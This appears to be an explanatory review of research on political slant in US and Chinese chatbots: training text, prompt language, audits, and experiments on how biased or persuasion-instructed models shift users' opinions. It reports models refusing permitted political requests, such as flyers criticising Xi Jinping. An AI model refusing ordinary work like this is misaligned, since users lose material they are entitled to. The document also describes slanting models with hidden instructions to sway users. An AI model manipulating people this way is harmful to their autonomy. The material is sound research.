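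The researchers compared the models' answers with those of people in only two countries, so a model that resembled Swedes or Canadians might also have come out closer to Americans than to Chinese people. The result therefore does not show that the models hold distinctively American values. The researchers suggest that AI may spread American liberal norms abroad, but they studied only the models' answers, not whether anyone adopts those norms.

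### How both findings can be true

The political audits and the moral questionnaires cover different subjects. Haslett and colleagues left out the World Values Survey's questions on political regimes and security because the data for China lacked answers to some of them. None of the 19 items they used concerns Taiwan, Xinjiang or Xi Jinping. Article 4 of China's AI rules does not require any particular view on casual sex, and a model can call Taiwan part of China and consider divorce acceptable without contradiction.

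Ozerov and CAISI compare models with other models, while Haslett and colleagues compare models with people. So DeepSeek can be more favourable to Beijing than GPT-4o is and still give answers about family life that most resemble those of Americans. Similarly, Chang and colleagues found that DeepSeek rated Xi higher than other models did but lower than it rated Macron.

The answer format may also contribute, because the questionnaires required a single number. A Chinese model that gives divorce a liberal score might still write a defense of traditional family values in free text. A test that let models explain their moral views would help settle this.

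The subject of a question therefore matters more to the user than the brand of the model. Qwen and ChatGPT may offer much the same outlook on whether to forgive an unfaithful partner but differ on Taiwan's elections. This supports the censorship view on subjects that the Chinese state controls and part of the supplier view on other subjects, because models from rival countries share a similar moral outlook.

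### Whose standard?

Several of these tests define slant as agreement with Beijing's official positions, so a model could get a higher pro-China score for stating a fact. For example, Chinese officials often repeat that Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, which is true.

Ozerov's scale measures which way an answer leans, not whether it is accurate, so an answer that scores 0 may still be wrong. GLM's reply that China violates human rights is well supported, but it falls at the critical end of the scale. A model that answered every such question accurately would probably score below 0, while one that hedged on well-documented abuses would score closer to the middle.

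CAISI's score counts only Chinese talking points, so a model could repeat the US government's position on every question and still score zero. The political setting is another reason for caution, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, holds that a good answer must acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty as a fact, whereas a Chinese official would consider the same answer wrong.

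Chinese developers face tests written from a Chinese perspective. CMMLU, a widely used Chinese exam for models, checks whether a model knows the country with questions on literature, traditional medicine and traffic rules. But China Media Project (2025) notes that CMMLU also has a "security study" section, with questions on China's military and US military strategy. The project distinguishes between filling gaps in a model's cultural knowledge and training it to reflect the needs of the Party-state.

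These objections weaken claims about how biased a given model is more than they weaken comparisons between models. If two models answer the same questions under the same rules, moving the neutral point shifts both scores but doesn't change the gap between them. Tests by a US agency, a Taiwanese legislator, a German company and university researchers in Qatar all found DeepSeek closer to Beijing's positions than most or all of the US models they tested. These testers have different interests, so it is unlikely that all four got this result by choosing a convenient standard. Answers to some questions, such as whether the camps in Xinjiang existed, can also be checked against evidence without relying on a political standard.

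The choice of questions is harder to correct for. A test only about subjects that embarrass Beijing can reveal bias in a Chinese model but may miss it in a US model. Some signs suggest that US models do not simply defend their own side. All seven models in the study by Alali and colleagues criticised US foreign policy, and Euronews' *Studie* (2026) reports research in which chatbots criticised Western leaders more than autocrats. But one question about imperialism tests a model far less thoroughly than hundreds about China. A fairer test would ask every model about Guantanamo Bay, the invasion of Iraq and US drone strikes in the same detail as Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan, and would score factual errors separately from political judgements.

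## Where the differences come from

A Chinese model that defends the camps in Xinjiang may do so because its developer must obey Chinese law, or because it learned from text that defends them. If the law is the main cause, this slant should depend on the developer's country, and US models should be largely free of it. If training text is the main cause, the slant should depend on the language of the question, and US models should show it too.

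The most thorough evidence about training text comes from six linked studies by Waight, Yang and colleagues in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026). The researchers, from five US universities, traced Chinese state media from the web into training text and then into models' answers. Zuckerman's essay discusses this research, and Fortune's figures for Claude and GPT come from it.

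### State media in the training text

The researchers started with two collections of "state-coordinated media", their term for news text that a government has scripted or selected. The first contains 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese central government, many of them in commercial papers. The second contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

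They compared both collections with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training set of web pages that includes almost 190 million documents in Chinese. Their software split each text into every run of five consecutive words and measured the overlap between texts by cosine similarity, the formula Haslett and colleagues used for moral ratings. A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. If two documents each contain 500 different runs, they need to share 100 of them:

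100 / √(500 × 500) = 0.2

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The share ranged from about 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, but stayed close to the overall rate among documents about football or the weather. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded all those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

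The researchers also report that matching documents outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. That ratio overstates the difference because it includes copies of state text anywhere on the web but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copies of both, the ratio was 12 to 1.

CulturaX is public, but the training text of ChatGPT and Claude is not. To test whether commercial models had seen the same material, the researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and asked it to continue. A phrase counted as memorised if the model's ending differed from the real one in fewer than about 40% of the characters.

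Two Claude models and three GPT models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as large a share as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Models memorise only a small part of the text they learn from, so even 3% suggests that these models had seen a lot of the text containing the phrases. Memorisation does not show that this text changed their answers.

### What the text does to a model

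The ideal test would be to train a commercial model twice, with and without state media, but outsiders can't do that. Waight and colleagues instead used Llama 2, an open-weight Meta model trained on very little Chinese text. They continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents from one of three sources: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects from the same years, or random web pages with the state-coordinated text removed.

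Every version then went through the same post-training in English. For 144 prompts about China, GPT-4o judged whether each version's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a Llama 2 without the extra pretraining. If the added text made no difference, each version would give the more favourable answer about half the time.

After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects in the same direction. Because the two kinds of news covered similar subjects, the gap between their effects suggests that the scripted wording itself had an effect.

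The researchers illustrate this with one question, which they put in Chinese to the original model and to each version trained on 64,000 documents:

| Extra pretraining | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" (translated) |
|---|---|
| None | Yes. China is "an autocratic country" whose central government holds the power |
| Random Chinese web pages | Yes. China is "an autocratic state with a unitary political system" |
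| Other state-controlled news | No. China is "a unitary socialist state" with a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | No. China's system "fully reflects people's democracy" and "China is a democratic country" |

The model trained on random web pages still called China autocratic, so learning more Chinese was not enough to change the answer to this question. Training on either kind of state news reversed the answer, but only the scripted articles led the model to call China a democracy, using the Party's own terms.

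The effect also spread to other languages. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a page on the project's website, reports that it was largest in languages written similarly to simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese. Models process text in short pieces called tokens, and these languages share many tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers in English changed less, so the researchers predicted that commercial models would be more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

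The experiment shows that state media can change a model's answers, but it probably doesn't show how much state media changed ChatGPT's. Llama 2 processed the scripted articles last, and later text tends to have more influence. In an article for the political science site Good Authority, the researchers say this calls for caution (*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*). Llama 2 also had little other Chinese text to balance the articles, though the researchers say they repeated the full experiment with the newer Llama 3.1.

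### The same question in two languages

The researchers tested the prediction by asking GPT-3.5 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer was originally Chinese. On average, 75.3% of the assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China. For questions on other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

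The researchers then used models as judges to cover more chatbots and countries. GPT-4o's answers about China were more favourable in Chinese 84% of the time. Models' answers about the United States and Britain were not clearly more or less favourable in Chinese, so the models were not simply more positive in that language. But several were more favourable in Chinese to Russia and North Korea, which have friendly relations with Beijing.

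The pattern also held for questions from real users. The researchers took 822 messages about Xi Jinping or the Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of political requests in WildChat, half were for text for school essays or work tasks, and 30% were for information or opinions.

The language gap could have other explanations. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably than people who write in English, even without state involvement. Post-training may also have taught models to adapt to their users, and a question's language is a clue to who is asking. The Llama experiment partly addresses the first explanation, since scripted news had more effect than general Chinese text, but it does little to address the second.

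If media control is the cause, the gap should also appear in other countries. The researchers chose 37 countries whose official language has at least 70% of its speakers living there, so that no other country's media would dominate the text in that language. They asked two GPT and two Claude models about 134 questions per country, both in that language and in English. The lower a country's press freedom, as measured by Reporters Without Borders, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government. For the countries with the freest press, the answers in their own languages were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so.

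The same pattern appeared when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language. It disappeared when they asked about the United States or China instead of the home country, so a general tendency to answer positively in a language such as Turkmen cannot explain it. But countries with little press freedom differ from Finland in many other ways, including how much people write online, and the correlation cannot separate these influences.

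Waight and colleagues acknowledge that their collections contain only part of what the Chinese state writes or influences, and that nobody can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one that wasn't trained on state media. They argue that no single study is decisive but that media control best explains all six results together. They found no evidence that governments had set out to influence AI models, though they expect some to try.

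### Newer models and the companies' responses

The researchers ran the paper's tests of commercial models between late 2023 and early 2025, so they repeated the tests on models that were current when the paper came out. *Model Audit*, another page on their website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the link with press freedom also persists.

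These repeats leave out questions that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions in the cross-national test, while GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. The results therefore describe only what the models write when they answer, and DeepSeek's come from a smaller and possibly unusual set.

*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models have memorised more state-coordinated phrases. Some of the increase may come from a change in method, because the newer models could write longer continuations and a match anywhere in a continuation counted. The comparison within each model is more reliable and shows that models complete state-coordinated phrases more often than general ones.

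DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable than its English one 59% of the time. This gap was small because its English answers were already very favourable. It called China's political system a "whole-process people's democracy" and its legal system "fundamentally fair and just". A small gap can therefore mean that a model is balanced in both languages or slanted in both.

*Cross-Model Audit* deals with this problem by comparing different models in the same language. It uses the Bradley–Terry method, which also underlies many sports rankings. Each model gets a strength *s*, and the probability that model i gives a more favourable answer than model j is

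P = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength on questions about China was about 40 times the average, so its answer should be more favourable to China than an average model's about 98% of the time (40/41). The Nature paper reports a similar result for two earlier models. DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of prompts, in English as well as Chinese. The researchers stress the role of training text, but their data also show a very consistent difference between developers.

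AI companies could help settle the matter by disclosing their training data. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded to requests for comment on the study, according to AP's *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026). DeepSeek and Baidu did not answer when Reporters Without Borders asked about their data sources and moderation. An Alibaba spokesperson said only that the company was "actively working to explore and build governance capabilities".

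Carlos Carrasco-Farré, an AI researcher in Barcelona who was not involved in the study, told AP that developers could avoid counting thousands of copies of one official story as thousands of independent sources. Removing the copies would also be a good test of the training-text explanation. If the gap between Chinese and English then shrank, state media would be a likely cause.

### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

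*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, September 2026) tested whether the language of a prompt changes models' answers about the war in Ukraine, in which China is not a direct party. Three US models (GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) rated their agreement with 20 statements about the war. Each model rated every statement ten times in each of 112 languages. Because the same US models answered in every language, the developer's nationality cannot explain differences between languages.

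The statements come in pairs. One, for example, calls Western sanctions an unjustified response to the war, and its partner calls them justified. Chupilkin calculated a balance for each language:

balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

The scale runs from −100 to 100, and negative scores favour Ukraine. The models favoured Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. The score was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

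Chupilkin then matched languages to the countries where they are official and found that the scores followed real political divisions. The scores had a correlation of 0.57 with favourable public opinion of Russia in 35 countries, and of 0.38 with failure to support Ukraine in United Nations votes in 183. Among 41 countries that gave Ukraine aid, the correlation with the amount, relative to the size of the economy, was −0.71, meaning that the models tended to be more pro-Ukrainian in the languages of bigger donors.

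The results for languages with little online text may be misleading. A model that handles Sango poorly might rate every statement near the middle, which would bring the balance closer to zero and look like sympathy for Russia. This problem is less likely to explain the result for aid, since most large donors are wealthy countries whose languages have plenty of text online.

Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training text, but did not trace any. Ordinary opinion could produce the same pattern, because people in Poland wrote in support of Ukraine without their government telling them to. Russian propaganda alone also doesn't easily explain why the models were slightly less pro-Ukrainian in Mandarin than in Russian. One possible reason is that Chinese media are friendly to Russia, while a lot of Russian-language text comes from Ukrainians and Russian exiles. The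 study is good evidence that language affects models' political answers, but weaker evidence that governments are responsible.

### Does the language or the developer matter more?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether the developer's country or the language of the question affects a model's answers more. Pan and Xu found that country mattered more for whether models refused to answer. But Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, found that language mattered more for the positions models took.

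Lim and Röttger drew 60 issues from more than 13,000 news articles. Thirty concern the United States, such as its plan to annex Greenland, and thirty China, such as its response to Covid-19. They worded each issue in three ways in both languages and inserted it into 100 realistic requests, such as "Write a letter to my boss about X", which made 36,000 prompts for each of two US and two Chinese models. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the responses as supportive, neutral, critical or refusals, after checking its labels against 500 from people.

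These are the results for the issues about China. The supportive and critical columns each include texts that took that side entirely or mostly.

| Model | Country | Supportive, English | Supportive, Chinese | Critical, English | Critical, Chinese | Refused, English | Refused, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | US | 11% | 31% | 33% | 18% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | US | 12% | 22% | 40% | 33% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
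| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 16% | 38% | 34% | 15% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Qwen-3 | China | 13% | 39% | 27% | 11% | 1.7% | 5.3% |

The four models were fairly similar in English, but all of them became more supportive of China when used in Chinese. GPT-4o-mini in Chinese was supportive almost twice as often as DeepSeek in English. Someone who switches from a Chinese model to a US one but keeps writing in Chinese may therefore still get more of the slant than expected.

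To compare the two effects, Lim and Röttger used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of proportions differ. If P and Q are the proportions of supportive, neutral and other texts in two conditions, and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

The result is 0 when the proportions are identical and grows as they differ more. Changing the language produced an average divergence of 0.0663, about a fifth more than the 0.0559 produced by changing the developer's country. Language mattered more on many issues about China, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, while the developer's country mattered more on several US issues, such as US influence in Latin America.

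*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) likewise reports differences between models and between languages. The study used 1,200 questions based on Chinese-language news to test DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Ozerov's audit also found that language had an effect, as did the country where an operator says the model is running.

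The studies conflict partly because of what each one counted. Pan and Xu counted refusals, which were rare in Lim and Röttger's writing tasks. Even in those tasks, both Chinese models refused more often in Chinese than in English when the subject was China, while the US models' rates barely changed.

The 99% result for DeepSeek-R1 can be consistent with how similar the models look in English here. The tests cover different versions of DeepSeek and different questions, and they use different kinds of score. A model whose answer is only slightly more favourable every time will win every comparison, even if both answers fall into the same broad category.

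### Post-training and pretraining

The evidence supports part of the simple explanation that post-training under Chinese law causes the refusals, while pretraining text causes the difference in positions.

If post-training causes refusals, further training should remove them without teaching the model the missing facts. Developers have altered several Chinese models this way, and Casademunt and colleagues found that some models have learned facts that their answers usually deny. Ozerov's results for altered versions of Qwen fit the view that pretraining affects a model's positions, because some of the lean remained. The Llama experiment is the most direct evidence for this view, since its versions differed only in their pretraining text and gave different answers.

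But post-training can affect positions too. DeepSeek V4 Pro used Party slogans in English, although English web text seldom repeats them approvingly. Its developer probably either chose unusual pretraining text or later trained the model to give such answers. The Chinese standard limits refusals, which gives companies a reason to do this later training. If Aleph Alpha is right, a few thousand post-training examples from Chinese models were enough to give Nvidia's Nemotron, a US model, some of the same slant.

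Pretraining can also cause a model to fail to answer. A model that has learned little about a censored subject might guess, as one may have done about Liu Xiaobo, or might have learned to decline when it is unsure.

US models' refusals are another problem for the simple explanation, because Chinese law does not require them. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models, most of them from US companies. It sent requests in English from Australia for material criticizing the leaders of ten countries, such as protest flyers. Osmonbekov (2026), in Fortune, reports average refusal rates of 34% for countries that restrict political speech, including China and Thailand, and 14% for freer ones.

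Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Llama 4 refused one about Xi, writing that criticising leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. The board could not determine the cause, but suggested that the models had absorbed bias from their training data or that companies had weighed their legal risks.

Differences between models from the same company suggest that post-training plays a part. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused three of the five requests for flyers about Xi, but Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for political material. The two probably learned from much of the same text, so the likelier explanation is that Google trained them differently to handle risky requests. Llama 4's mention of Chinese law suggests that the training text matters too, because a model can apply a foreign speech law only if it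 has learned about it.

Lim and Röttger warn that they cannot separate the effect of a developer's nationality from that of the data it used in pretraining and post-training. A better test would compare a Chinese model before and after post-training, in both languages. If the model already favoured Beijing in Chinese before post-training but rarely declined a question, the simple explanation would look much stronger. Researchers could run this test on open-weight models whose developers publish both versions.

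### Where law and text overlap

Chinese law also affects pretraining directly, through its rules on filtering training text. A Chinese model may therefore acquire a slant in pretraining from this legally required filtering as well as from the web text itself.

The Chinese government's control of newspapers also affects the Chinese text that US companies collect, even if no official contacts those companies. The censorship view is right that the state is a cause of slant, but the state's influence also extends to models it does not regulate, as the supplier view holds.

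Even if a developer has removed state media from the training text, web search gives them a third way into chatbots' answers. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a tough policy towards China, points out that many Western news sites charge readers and block AI companies' software. State media are usually free and open, so chatbots often send users to them instead.

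NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots, ten of them Western, on ten false claims from Chinese state media or pro-China social media users. It concluded that people who use chatbots in Mandarin are far more likely to see such claims than those who use them in English. NewsGuard attributes this to the sources available in each language, but a chatbot can draw on those sources through training or search. Asking the same questions with search switched off would help show which matters more.

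## Whether a model's slant changes what users believe

Experiments on whether slanted answers change people's opinions differ in how strongly the model promotes a view. In a few, people read or discuss the model's default output, which is closest to what chatbot users normally get. In others, researchers deliberately slant the model or instruct it to persuade people. The effects are usually larger when the model promotes a view more strongly.

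### Accurate summaries with a lean

The best test of unintended slant comes from *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 1,912 people, chosen to resemble the US population, read summaries of two events in American history: the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and student protests in 1968 that demanded courses on the history and culture of people of colour.

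Each person read one of four versions, all factually accurate. One came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the first of those three, the researchers told GPT-4o only to act as a historian and teacher, so any slant was the model's own. For the other two, they gave it a set of liberal or conservative opinions to write from.

Participants then gave their views on related current issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

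| Version | Average opinion | Cohen's d against Wikipedia | Chance that its reader is more liberal than a Wikipedia reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | 50% |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 | 54% |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 | 58% |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 | 46% |

The default text moved the average by a tenth of a point, as if one reader in ten had moved a full step, from "moderate" to "somewhat liberal", and everyone else had stayed the same.

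To see what a d of 0.14 means for individuals, pick one reader of GPT-4o's default text and one reader of Wikipedia at random. If opinions in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the probability that the GPT-4o reader is the more liberal one is

P = Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.14 / 1.414) = Φ(0.099) ≈ 0.54

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In a hundred such pairs, the GPT-4o reader would be more liberal in about 54 and the Wikipedia reader in about 46. Nobody could guess from a person's opinions which text they had read.

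Even this small effect is uncertain. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default text had no significant effect in any of the three groups. This may be only because effects are harder to detect in smaller groups. If each version had about 478 readers, d would need to be roughly 0.13 to be statistically significant, and 0.14 is barely above that. In a group a third of that size, d would need to be about 0.22. But the researchers also ran a test that can detect evidence for no effect, and they found moderate evidence for it in all three groups. The overall result could therefore be a real but tiny effect, or partly luck.

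Slant also may not have caused the effect. GPT-4o's writing differs from Wikipedia's in non-political ways, and Wikipedia's account isn't perfectly neutral. The comparison between the liberal and conservative versions avoids much of this problem because the same model wrote both. Their readers ended up 0.31 points apart, which is good evidence that framing can shift opinions even when every statement is true.

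The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts. The conservative version had a significant effect only on people who were already conservative. One possible reason is that GPT-4o writes more convincingly when the requested slant matches its own. The model also tended to frame other events of this kind, including anti-union protests and race riots, in a liberal way by default, but the experiment measured readers' reactions to only two events.

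People can still learn facts from a slanted summary. In Karell, Shu and colleagues' *Generating the Past* (2025), which used the same two events, people who read AI summaries remembered more facts than people who read Wikipedia. The advantage held when the summaries were politically slanted and when readers knew that AI had written them. In a smaller experiment with 193 people, those who read an AI summary of the Seattle strike also remembered more facts than those who read a blog post by experts.

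The design of that smaller experiment favoured the AI summary. The researchers took the test questions from the experts' blog post, gave ChatGPT the questions and answers, and told it to include that information. The experts had written their post without knowing the questions. Even so, the two papers together suggest that the same summary can improve readers' knowledge and slightly shift their opinions.

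### Talking with an ordinary chatbot

In a conversation, users can ask for the other side or challenge a claim, so a slant in the model's first answer might matter less. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers set the models up as discussion partners and did not tell them to persuade anyone.

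Three quarters of the participants discussed one of 12 policy topics, and the rest, a control group, discussed travel. The topics covered 65 proposals, such as paying every adult $1,000 a month, ending emissions from coal by 2035 and letting entertainment chatbots give offensive answers. People rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation, which lasted ten minutes on average.

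About 44% of those who discussed policy said the chatbot had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on US policy and 1.30 points on rules for chatbots. Those averages count movement in either direction, and some of it is noise because people seldom give the same rating twice. But views shifted significantly compared with the control group.

The researchers then compared the average change in support for each proposal with the change in an earlier deliberative poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. There was no such link in the travel group, so discussing the topic itself seems to have caused it.

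Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' influence is broadly beneficial, but the test can't fully separate information from slant. If people in the polls usually moved in the direction the models already lean, a slanted model would also pass the test.

The chatbot conversations also lacked one benefit of the polls. Deliberation had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points. After the chatbot conversations, the gap was 0.03 points wider, which is indistinguishable from no change. The researchers suggest that chatbots may be more inclined than fellow citizens who disagree to tell people what they want to hear, but did not test this.

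This study includes DeepSeek, so it is the closest thing so far to a comparison of how US and Chinese models affect their users. The researchers tested for differences between the six models on each topic and found a significant one only for US emissions targets. With 12 topics, one result that strong would occur by chance about 11% of the time, and it was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Participants rated DeepSeek as accurate, compelling and enjoyable to talk to and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these measures, but the two models had similar effects on opinion.

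The test would have missed small differences, however. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each of two groups to detect a true effect of size d four times out of five:

n ≈ 15.7 / d²

With 43 people per group, the study could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.6 or larger, which is more than twice the effect of GPT-4o's liberal summaries. The average movement across all topics was also similar for the six models. That comparison includes many more people, but it measures only how far views moved, not in which direction.

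The choice of topics limits the result even more. All 65 proposals concerned US taxes and benefits, energy, voting rules or the design of chatbots. The Chinese government has no official line on ranked-choice voting, so there was little reason to expect DeepSeek to answer differently from GPT-5. The finding fits the earlier evidence that Chinese and US models give similar answers outside the subjects Beijing controls, but we can't infer from it what would happen if the same people asked DeepSeek about Taiwan.

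### Slant that researchers add

Researchers can test the effect of a stronger slant by writing it into the text themselves. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, using the summaries that search engines place above their results. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one that stressed either benefits or harms.

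The researchers measured people's attitudes to the issue, what they intended to do themselves and whether they supported related policies. The table gives Cohen's d compared with the pages without a summary. A positive number means people became more favourable.

| Outcome | Summary stressed benefits | Summary stressed harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Personal intentions | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
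| Support for policies | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

Summaries about harms and summaries about benefits both changed attitudes by about as much as the liberal history texts changed political opinions, even though the summaries were only one part of a page of results. The summaries about harms also clearly changed intentions and policy views. Those about benefits did not, but the difference between the two kinds of summary was small enough that it could be due to chance.

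These figures matter because far more people read search summaries than discuss politics with a chatbot. But real summaries will often mention both sides, and people searching at home may scroll past them. The experiment shows how much a one-sided summary can sway someone who looks at the page.

Summaries that stressed benefits had more effect on the attitudes of people who knew less about the subject. Xu and colleagues did not find this pattern in the attitudes of people who read about harms, so the evidence is mixed. If the pattern is real, it is a reason to worry about subjects that most foreigners know little about, such as local government in Xinjiang.

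#### Suggestions while people write

A model can also influence people who haven't asked it anything. Many email and word-processing programs now suggest how to finish a sentence. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant that favoured one side. The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

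In a survey afterwards, people's attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position by almost half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. That is several times the tenth of a point that GPT-4o's default history summaries produced, although the two studies asked about different issues.

The suggestions had more effect when they appeared as people wrote than when people read them as ordinary text. The researchers conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the assistant's views into their own writing. But PsyPost reports that attitudes also shifted among people who accepted none of the suggested words, so that can't be the only cause. Seeing a suggestion may be enough to bring one argument to mind before the writer thinks of another.

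Commercial assistants are seldom this one-sided. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people develop ideas while writing with a slanted assistant, calls such a tool an "analytic extreme" that makes the process easier to observe. It also points out that any assistant has to choose which examples and arguments to offer, even if its developer wants it to avoid politics. A Chinese model that suggests "Taiwan, China" in a business report would be a mild example of slant. No experiment described here measured the effect of such a small suggestion.

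#### Chatbots with a hidden party

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a chatbot that was liberal, conservative or neutral. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time, and set its slant by adding a hidden instruction to each message. Participants knew only that they would be using an AI model.

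In one task, people gave their opinion on two obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end by divorce, before and after asking the chatbot about each one. About 81% began with some version of "What is covenant marriage?", and only about 6% asked what the model thought. Most were looking something up, as many people do with real chatbots.

The slant still affected them. Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot became more favourable to ideas that conservatives usually support than Democrats who talked with the neutral one did. Republicans who talked with the liberal chatbot became less favourable to those ideas. The conservative chatbot also made people in both parties less favourable to ideas that liberals usually support, but on those ideas the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one.

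The researchers found that the neutral chatbot had itself moved both parties in the liberal direction on those subjects. It had looked balanced beforehand, refusing to take a side on 76% of the propositions in the Political Compass Test. Perhaps most people like a wildlife law more after reading a plain description of it. Whatever the reason, a model that scores as neutral in an audit can still change people's opinions.

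In the second task, people acted as a city's mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They discussed their plan with the chatbot and then made a final decision. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot moved about 8% of the budget from education and welfare to safety and veterans. Republicans who used the liberal one moved about the same share in the opposite direction.

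In this study, 48% of participants asked for the model's opinion, so many were treating it as an adviser. The researchers found no significant difference between the three versions in persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, but their framing differed. For example, the conservative version's replies focused more on security, and the liberal version's more on fairness.

These shifts are larger than those from the history summaries, but people had little reason to stick to a budget for an imaginary city. Each combination of party and chatbot had only about 50 people, and the researchers had deliberately made the slant strong. About half of those who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and it did not influence them measurably less, but the sample was too small to show that recognising a slant makes no difference.

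### Models told to persuade

In the most extreme experiments, the model's only task is to change someone's mind. These suggest how much a model could change people's views if its developer or operator wanted it to.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which side to argue. Participants rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes.

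Across the conditions tested, the models shifted people's views by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group, and by 15.2 points among those who disagreed at the start. A model with every feature tuned for persuasion would shift views by an estimated 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed.

Models persuaded people more in conversation, but a written message alone had most of the effect. A fixed 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved people by about 7 points, and a conversation added about 3 more. In another experiment, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages about policies moved readers by 9.74 points on a scale of the same length. Reading a single answer could therefore change someone's mind if the answer argues for a position.

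Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what made the models persuasive. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to appeal to people's moral values did worse than both. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

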